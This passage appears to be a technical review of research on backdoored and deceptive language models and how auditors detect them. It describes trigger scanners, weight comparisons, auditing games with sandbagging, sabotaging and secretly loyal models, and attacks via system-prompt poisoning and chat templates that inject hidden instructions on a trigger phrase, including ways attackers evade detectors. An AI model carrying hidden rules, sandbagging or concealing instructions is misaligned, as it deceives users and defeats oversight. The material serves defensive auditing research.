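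The scanner tests only strings that the model has already produced, so it avoids a blind search over trillions of token sequences. It also doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In one family of very small models, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

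| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Downloaded models, 7B and 13B | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 | 2 |

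The scanner succeeded in 36 of 41 cases for the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 for insecure code. In the failures, either the second step didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger didn't reach the top ten. In one successful case, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Someone scanning a public repository with thousands of models would need a much tighter estimate of the false-alarm rate.

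The first three steps don't require knowing what the hidden rule does, but the fourth requires a way to measure changes in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another, based on a code-analysis tool, for insecure code. To catch the vendor X rule, an auditor would already have to suspect biased recommendations and write a measure for them. The team tested mainly fixed phrases as triggers. They warn that triggers may depend on context, and that attackers could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

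### The test with 512 generations

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model with a less rigid trigger leaks its poisoned data. When a user expresses obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, in any words, their model quotes the villain. They sampled 512 short texts from it without giving it a question, and another AI model labelled only one as related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

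At that rate, an auditor would need about 5,000 samples to collect ten related texts. The scanner's second step keeps only fragments that recur across many outputs, so it would discard a lone example. More samples might not help much, because poisoned examples that express the same enthusiasm in hundreds of different ways share no string for the scanner to recover.

Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner. They used one sampling setting, where the scanner uses 510, and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the 36 out of 41, which concerns fixed phrases, but it shows that the scanner's starting assumption can fail for a rule that responds to a topic or an attitude. If someone trained the vendor X rule on varied questions about accounting software, the model might leak a few of those questions, which would look harmless.

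### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Other methods read the activations. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that such probes can accurately detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They built the probes from generic pairs of contrasting statements rather than examples of the backdoor.

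A probe of this kind detects the rule only when it fires, so it needs a triggered input. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume an auditor has prompts that activate the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, add that the probes require a hypothesis about the behaviour. For example, a probe built on the contrast between harmful and harmless intentions may not detect an assistant that recommends vendor X in a friendly tone.

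Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed view. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few items from a long list:

```
x ≈ b + Σ h_j · d_j
```

Each d_j is a direction called a feature, h_j is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Most h_j are zero for any one input, so researchers can look at the few active features and try to work out what each one responds to.

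Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on two models (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) that switch from English to French or German after a trigger phrase. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and general text, so that a feature for "French" wouldn't be mistaken for a feature for the trigger. They scored each feature from 0 to 1, with high scores for features active on triggered prompts and little else. In the larger model, the best features scored 1.00.

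A feature that detects the trigger may not control the model's response to it. Some features that detected the trigger perfectly made almost no difference when the researchers switched them off or on, so an auditor who deletes a suspicious feature can't assume that the rule is gone. The effective features were in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Removing selected features there cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3%.

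These scores depend on knowing the trigger. To imitate a blind audit, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger phrase. At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features still scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but at a later layer the French score was only 0.17. Even with these autoencoders, the researchers needed triggered prompts to find the right feature among many thousands. They conclude that tracing how a trigger leads to its behaviour requires examples that contain the trigger.

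Haselhorst and colleagues scan for triggers using activations, without any triggered examples. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn the hidden rule. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

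For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although those prompts don't trigger the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, relevant groups ranked well above chance. When the team altered the training to hide the difference, the backdoor's success rate on triggered prompts fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, but they tried this on only one backdoor.

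The method produces a ranked list of topics to investigate, and a clean model's list would also have something at the top. It helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. It looks more promising than trigger reconstruction for a rule triggered by a topic, such as vendor X, provided the prompts include questions about business software.

### Comparing a model with its base

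Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so an auditor can look for what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods for finding these changes on backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Some methods compare the base and fine-tuned models' activations on ordinary text, others their output probabilities, and others their weights.

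The weight comparison starts by subtracting one matrix from another and breaking the difference into simple parts:

```
ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = Σ σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ
```

Each part adds a direction u_i to the suspect's residual stream, with strength σ_i, when the model's internal state matches the pattern v_i. The auditor takes the four strongest parts of each matrix and translates each u_i into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, using a lens that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final output. If the fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

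The best version put a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The settings covered a fixed reply, an unwanted topic, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. Petrowitsch and colleagues say this score is meant for comparing methods, because computing it requires knowing the word in advance. A real auditor would have to read the lists and decide what looked odd.

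The methods also fail in different ways. If an attacker trains the model to match its base on ordinary inputs, comparisons of activations and outputs lose most of their signal, while the best weight comparison is largely unaffected. Rearranging the weights or training only certain parts of the model hides the backdoor from weight comparison but not from the other two methods. Because no method withstood both kinds of evasion, an auditor with access to the base model should use at least two.

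Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls. The comparison had found the topic of the fine-tuning, which need not be a backdoor. Similarly, "vendor X" might appear in the weight changes of a model that an honest reseller of vendor X had fine-tuned on its own catalogue.

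Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses weight differences to look for the trigger instead of the behaviour, and never runs the suspect model. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the weight change acts on that token:

```
s(k) = average over matrices of ‖ ΔW · x[k] ‖
z(k) = ( s(k) − mean(k) ) / spread(k)
```

The vector x[k] is the token's representation at the layer in question, which Khilar obtains by running the trusted base model. The mean and spread come from comparing clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. Five such versions and a separate reference are enough. The second line corrects for the tendency of every fine-tuning run to strengthen the same directions. Token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Without this correction, the method recovered nothing.

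On two small models, with roughly 350 million parameters each, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers. But when an attacker moved the backdoor to layers outside the scanned range and filled the scanned layers with plausible changes, the method found none of 16. When an attacker included the detection score in the training objective, it found neither of 2. Some versions of these attacks did not make the backdoor less reliable. In one test, Khilar also restored all the scanned weights to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the trigger but not the weights that make the model respond to it.

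### Classifying weight changes, and what TrojAI learned

A classifier can learn what poisoned weight changes generally look like, without searching for a particular word. It trains on many clean and poisoned adapters for the same base model, each summarised by statistics such as the relative sizes of the σ_i. It then labels each adapter as clean or poisoned but does not identify the trigger.

In the published results that Khilar summarises, some classifiers separate poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter receives a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One study needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In another, the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, and thresholds that worked at one size did not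 work at the other. Such classifiers mainly recognise attacks like those in their training sets.

TrojAI, a much longer US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, reached a similar conclusion. It had several teams build detectors and tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis as fast and most effective on smaller models with reference sets. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out statistically. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that activates its backdoor, needed more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

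Detectors built for images often failed on text, and adapting them took the teams considerable work. The teams also found that models can develop "natural Trojans", harmful shortcuts that nobody planted. For example, a model may associate cows with grass because its training pictures always show them together. Attackers can exploit these shortcuts too, so a detector that flags one has found a real weakness but not evidence of sabotage. There is still no known way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

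Reese and colleagues argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or conversational context. Less than two weeks later, Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner, which avoids much of the search by starting from training data that the model leaks. Reese and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too strong for fixed phrases that a model has memorised, but it still looks about right for a trigger like the one in the 512-generation test.

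### Small edits and the original weights

Lazarus undermines several of these methods. The attacker doesn't train the model on poisoned conversations, so the scanner has no memorised examples to extract. The altered neurons stay almost inactive on ordinary prompts, which leaves little difference in activations or outputs to detect. Changing seven neurons out of thousands would barely affect statistics averaged over the whole model.

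But the altered file differs from the original in a distinctive way. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons and none elsewhere. Pogorelec quotes the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says that reliable detection "requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights", which means subtracting one set of weights from the other. If a model is supposed to be an exact copy, a matching checksum is enough to show that it hasn't been altered. If it is a fine-tuned version, the auditor has to check whether the changes are spread out or concentrated in a few places. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after every update.

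Without the original model, an auditor has to judge whether a few neurons look strange in themselves, but models that nobody has tampered with also contain unusual neurons. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify anomalous weight edits. Zeng and colleagues found that, without a reference model, detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints but also 9.7% of clean ones.

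Suppose 1% of the models an operator considers contain such an edit. A clean result from one of these detectors lowers the chance that a model has been edited to about 0.1%, while an alarm raises it to only about 9%. The detectors are therefore useful for choosing which models to examine further, but an operator who rejected every flagged model would discard about ten clean ones for each edited one. These figures describe edits made by one known method, and an attacker could try to make the altered neurons look more ordinary.

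An auditor who lacks the original weights can still try Haselhorst and colleagues' method, which works with a related public model in place of the true base and gave a weak signal with a model from a different family. It hasn't been tested on a Lazarus edit, and it is weak against arbitrary trigger strings. The auditor can also ask the supplier for the original weights or a signed checksum, which would be more conclusive than any of the scans if the supplier can be trusted.

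Even a perfect comparison with the base model can show only what changed after the base was published. In the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, the 250 poisoned documents are in the base model's training data. The base model therefore already contains the hidden rule, and a fine-tuned copy can inherit it without any suspicious difference between the two.

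## Blind tests of auditors against models with hidden behaviour

An auditor who has no original model to compare with has to investigate the model itself, often without knowing what kind of behaviour to look for. Researchers measure how well this works with an auditing game. A red team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a blue team that doesn't know what the red team did examines the model and tries to identify the behaviour. The blue team's report is easy to score because the red team knows the answer.

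Marks and colleagues (2025) applied this design to language models in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model's hidden aim was to get high scores from the program that rated its answers during training. Three of the four blue teams discovered this aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

People who have learned a model's hidden behaviour can't repeat the blind test on that model, so researchers have increasingly given the blue team's job to AI agents. One such agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

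### A game with decoys

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the blue team's job harder by including models that did not sandbag. The red team supplied two models that did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and three decoys that performed normally but had quirks, such as using too many double negatives.

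The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three decoys. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Coin flips would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. A test with one team and five models can't give a reliable detection rate. Black-box methods also mostly worked in a trial game with simpler models. But the test shows how easily harmless oddities mislead an auditor, since the probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also responded to the decoys' habits.

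Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the decoys, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a task other than the one the model was sandbagging didn't work. To remove the vendor X rule this way, someone would probably have to train the assistant on questions about accounting software, so they would need to know the topic already.

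### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a much larger set of test models for AI auditors. All 56 models are based on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, and combined each version with two ways of training the model not to confess.

Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary replies. Others depend on context. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

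Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from synthetic documents describing a fictional AI system, PRISM-4, that behaves that way. To make the models hide the behaviour, the researchers trained some on answers that don't reveal it. They trained the rest with a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that do reveal it, and these models hid it better.

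The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target model and set that model's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

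Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the target:

- **Prefilling** lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply.
- **User sampling** makes the target write the user's next message.
- **Text completion** makes the target continue a plain text that has no chat format.

In the assisted version of each tool, a second AI model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and returns the results to the agent.

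| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Assisted text completion's 58.0% average combines very different results for the two ways of implanting a behaviour. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger. The four groups of models are the same size, so its average on models trained from demonstrations must have been about 31%. It probably worked better on the document-trained models because it asks a model to write documents, and these models learned their behaviour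 from documents. The trigger scanner in the previous section also relied on models repeating their training data.

White-box tools gave mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the corresponding demonstration-trained models they made almost no difference, and on the more secretive models they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations, often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

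But a white-box tool sometimes helped a lot with a particular behaviour. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, which don't use the model's internals, both reached 15.

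The model that favours Anthropic researchers comes closest to having a hidden rule with a trigger. Chat alone rarely exposed this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. With assisted user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated users from other companies. A model trained on the vendor X rule might similarly invent users who ask about accounting software, but an auditor would still have to notice the topic and compare the answers.

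### Evidence that auditors don't use

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

Agents often use a tool badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. The assisted tools automate much of this work, which explains most of their advantage.

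Tools can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They therefore missed behaviours that an agent with no extra tool would usually have found.

Even when agents see the right evidence, they may draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents misread it as a tendency to please the user. Agents stronger than Haiku 4.5 may well make fewer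 of these mistakes, though AuditBench doesn't test this.

In Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work inside Anthropic while behaving mostly normally elsewhere, but didn't train them to hide the sabotage. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of these models and for two benign ones. A human auditor then had two hours to judge all five.

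The human auditor classified every model correctly, but the agent's overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent almost always recorded the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The human recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

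Average scores are a poor way to look for behaviour that needs a trigger. If ten of 2,100 conversations activate a hidden rule, and each scores 10 instead of 1, the average rises by only about 0.04. Sorting the conversations by score would put all ten at the top.

### The secret loyalty and what auditors knew

The saboteurs' auditor knew to look for sabotage. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Lamerton and Roger (2026), measures how much such advance knowledge matters. They fine-tuned open-weight models of three sizes to serve the interests of one politician. If a user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encourages the user to act. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant.

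The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and in at most 1% when a different politician stood to benefit. Lamerton and Roger then audited these three models and four variants, with five levels of prior knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection by static black-box methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
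| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician who benefits | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | Direct confirmation, no longer a search |

The static methods used fixed sets of prompts, including direct questions, prefilled answers and invented user messages. Each combination of model, method and level produced 30 responses. None of the 3,150 responses at the first three levels led to a detection. Even auditors who knew the condition failed, because they still had to guess which politician the model served. Once auditors knew the politician, the best result was 5 detections in 30 responses, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. In three variants trained with a much smaller share of poisoned data, the detection rate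 never exceeded about 3%.

Petri, which adapts its questions to the model's answers, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untouched ones at the first three levels. With complete information it often elicited the behaviour, but the smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. An auditor therefore needs a comparison to confirm a loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the static audit of one model with four other politicians' names, they detected apparent loyalty in 4% to 8% of responses for those names, compared with 18% for the real beneficiary.

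In principle, an auditor could run this comparison for every plausible politician and condition. Testing 200 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. For the purchasing assistant, a complaint from one of vendor X's competitors could save the auditor most of a similar search.

Inspecting the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had an AI model rate how concerning they were, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the poisoned part. At 6.25%, three of five did, and at about 3%, one of three did. An auditor could learn from a single poisoned conversation who benefits and under what circumstances, which is everything auditors lacked at level 1.

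These numbers are small, though. A random sample of 100 from the first dataset would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so probably fewer than half of them got the top rating. The method also depends on poison being fairly common. A sample of 100 would almost certainly include none of the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues hid in a pre-training dataset. Attackers might write examples that look harmless, and an auditor who has only the finished model has no data to inspect.

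### Training a copy to expose the behaviour

Auditors who can train a copy of the model have another way to test a suspicion. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has it in some hidden form. They train the model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a small share p of the trainable parameters to change. They then compute

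```
R = score after training a share p of the parameters
    ÷ score after training all of them
```

The score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. An R near 1 means a small change was enough, which suggests the behaviour was already present. The auditor compares R with its value for other models or behaviours.

Kane and colleagues tested five models that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review their answers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless controls. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, all five models learned their own hidden behaviour faster than the controls did. The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their base model, using examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly.

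The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. To check the purchasing assistant, an auditor could train one copy to favour vendor X and others to favour its competitors, then see which copy learns its preference most easily. Nobody has tried this on a rule like the purchasing assistant's, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

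In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) instead train a fresh model to imitate the suspect model's answers to ordinary chat questions. They tried this on 14 of the document-trained AuditBench models. Under the most direct of three system prompts, the original models disclosed their hidden behaviour in about 22% of answers and the copies in 65%, with each copy measured at the stage of training when its disclosure rate was highest. The copies had apparently learned the behaviour more thoroughly than they had learned to conceal it.

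The gains were much smaller for models trained with KTO not to confess, and for copies built on a different base model. Prasanna and colleagues chose models that seemed to be aware of their own behaviour. They note that a model with a backdoor may lack this awareness, in which case neither it nor its copy could confess.

### How far the results carry over

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to find it. The success rates therefore don't measure false alarms, which were the blue team's main problem in the sandbagging game. Many of the behaviours also appear without a rare trigger. With chat alone, the agent found one model family's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. That is probably weak evidence that it could find a rule that activates once in 10,000 conversations.

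The way researchers implant a behaviour may also make it unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours with several training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed them about equally often. One behaviour, a preference for Italian dishes whenever food came up, closely resembles the vendor X rule. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of tests on directly trained models and 16.3% on models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers blended the behaviour into a model's normal training, which is more realistic. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the best results generally required a reference model.

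For behaviour that nobody planted, white-box tools have so far done worse. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours from models' responses to mostly real user prompts. An AI investigator then edited each prompt to find the cause of the behaviour. For example, one model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread the code in only 1 of 30.

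These experiments supplied the test questions. A second AI model received a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in plain English. None of the three improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

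Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the contrast with auditing games arises because narrow fine-tuning leaves a concept active where it doesn't belong. An auditor can then look for anything in the activations unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Only 0.6% of the true claims came with an autoencoder description of the link.

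An auditor looking for a hidden rule needs that link, because a rule is a claim about what the model would do if the trigger were absent. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a similar limit when they tested whether the descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Improvements that helped on most of their other tests didn't help on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

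Other evidence supports the tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave it to agents auditing the model from Marks and colleagues' game. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. During a real audit, the method's descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and led the auditors to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues reply that another AI model could guess that cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

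Their test is narrower than a full audit because it starts after somebody has noticed a strange behaviour and excludes tools that alter the activations. An auditor who already has a suspicious answer can also skip the prediction and edit the prompt, as the investigator did, for about one or two dollars per case. If a customer complained about a recommendation of vendor X, the operator could replace "accounting" with "payroll" in the prompt and run the complete assistant again. This might reveal the condition wherever the rule is stored, but it wouldn't show which part of the assistant to replace.

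The auditing games don't test that last step, because the red teams always put the hidden behaviour in the weights. Even then, the behaviour can depend on the deployment around the model. The document-trained AuditBench models learned how a system called PRISM-4 behaves, and during each audit a system prompt identified them as PRISM-4. An auditor who received only the weight files wouldn't have known to use that name, and might have tested a model that behaved differently.

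## Experiments with system prompts and chat templates

An attacker can plant a rule in the system prompt without any training, just by adding a sentence. The model follows the rule for the same reason that it follows the operator's own instructions. An auditor needs to know how reliably the model follows it and whether anything reveals that it is there.

### Sentences added to the system prompt

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, consider an attacker who can edit the system prompt but can't change the model or control what users type. The attacker might exploit a flaw in a software library, or might publish a customised assistant in an app store with their instruction already in its system prompt. The app-store route requires no break-in, because the attacker writes the system prompt.

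They tested five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were judging the emotion of a sentence, spotting spam, finding flaws in code, solving logic problems and comparing decimal numbers. They made three kinds of change to the prompt:

- **A direct instruction**, for example to lower every score, was highly effective on every model and task.
- **Examples with wrong answers** mainly affected questions that resembled the examples. The effect was stronger in longer conversations, where earlier answers stayed in the context.
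- **Examples with right answers but faulty reasoning** usually misled models that answer directly. They had a moderate effect on large reasoning models and little on the small one.

Guo and Cai grade each attack as highly, partly or not effective and give no percentages, so their results don't show how often an attack would fail.

An auditor who checks only the answers in the faulty-reasoning examples will find no mistake, because faulty reasoning can produce correct answers. Treating the digits after the decimal point as a whole number correctly makes 10.22 larger than 10.11, but it also wrongly makes 7.18 larger than 7.8. Users can't easily protect themselves either. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step didn't help with the decimals, and users avoided the error only by spelling out the correct method.

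A direct instruction to lower every score has no trigger, so a few ordinary test questions would expose it. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rules with a condition, which are closer to the vendor X rule. The instruction was to give a text a particular label if it contained a certain word or sentence. The paper used an altered chat template to add this instruction to the system prompt of six open models, and added it directly to the system prompt of three commercial models. In both cases, the model received the whole rule with every request.

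The commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2) gave the attacker's label in 91% to 100% of triggered cases, depending on the task. The open models varied much more. When they sorted product reviews into six categories, a trigger word produced the attacker's label in 17% to 79% of cases. The test set contained all six categories equally often, so an accurate model with no hidden rule would also give that label about 17% of the time. In the weakest result, then, the rule had no effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commercial models gave the attacker's label more often because they follow instructions more reliably.

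A rule that is always in the prompt can also affect requests it wasn't meant for. One open model, Mistral-Small, classified messages as spam or legitimate with 77% accuracy before the attack. With the trigger-word rule in its prompt, its accuracy on messages without the trigger fell to 52%. Giving every message the same label would have scored about 50%, so the model was probably applying the rule to nearly everything. An operator who did even minimal testing would notice the problem.

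Anyone who reads the prompt can find the added sentence, but recognising it as hostile is harder. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for malicious instructions in 40 altered templates, five times each. It flagged them in 15 of the 200 readings, and it flagged none of the original templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better. But a sentence that recommends vendor X looks like any other business instruction, so a reviewer, human or AI, can't tell that it doesn't belong without knowing what the operator meant the prompt to contain.

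### Asking the assistant about its instructions

A user who can't read the prompt might ask the assistant whether it has instructions about vendors. Neither of these studies tried this on its poisoned assistants, so neither gives a success rate. The assistant has the hidden sentence in its context and may well repeat it, but the same prompt can include an instruction not to disclose it. *Canary*, a scanner for chat templates, found a published template that instructed the model not to mention its hidden instructions. If the assistant reports a rule, the operator should investigate, but a denial is weak evidence that there isn't one.

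Questioning works even less well when the rule is in the chat template, because the hidden instruction may not be in the context when the user asks about it.

### A condition in the chat template

Fogel and colleagues put the condition into the template's program code, so that the hidden instruction enters the context only when the user's latest message contains a certain phrase. It then comes first, ahead of the operator's system prompt:

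```
altered(m) = π + original(m)    if the latest user message in m contains τ
             original(m)        otherwise
```

Here m is the conversation, original(m) is the text the publisher's template produces from m, τ is the trigger phrase and π is the hidden instruction.

A template involves no randomness, so without the trigger both versions produce identical text, and the unchanged model processes it the same way. In the *BadTemplate* experiments, the model had to determine whether the condition was met, and Mistral-Small apparently did this poorly. Here a program checks the condition, which the model never receives.

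If the purchasing assistant's template contains a rule like this, the assistant will honestly answer no when a user asks, "Do you have any hidden instructions?"

The attacker can plant a trigger without access to the operator's systems by downloading a popular model, adding fewer than ten lines to its chat template and publishing the result under another name. Model developers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers produce most of the compressed GGUF files that people run, so a copy from an unfamiliar account is not unusual.

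### The four-way test

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: the original or altered template, with or without the trigger in the prompt. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

Each condition rules out a different explanation. The trigger phrase was a natural request that might change a model's answers by itself, so the researchers also tried it with the original template. The altered template without the trigger shows whether the rule stays inactive. Only the combination of the two should cause harm. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the models:

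| Model | Original template, no trigger | Original template, trigger | Altered template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 96.0% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 92.2% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 9.8% |
| Mistral, 7B | 85.8% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 2.6% |

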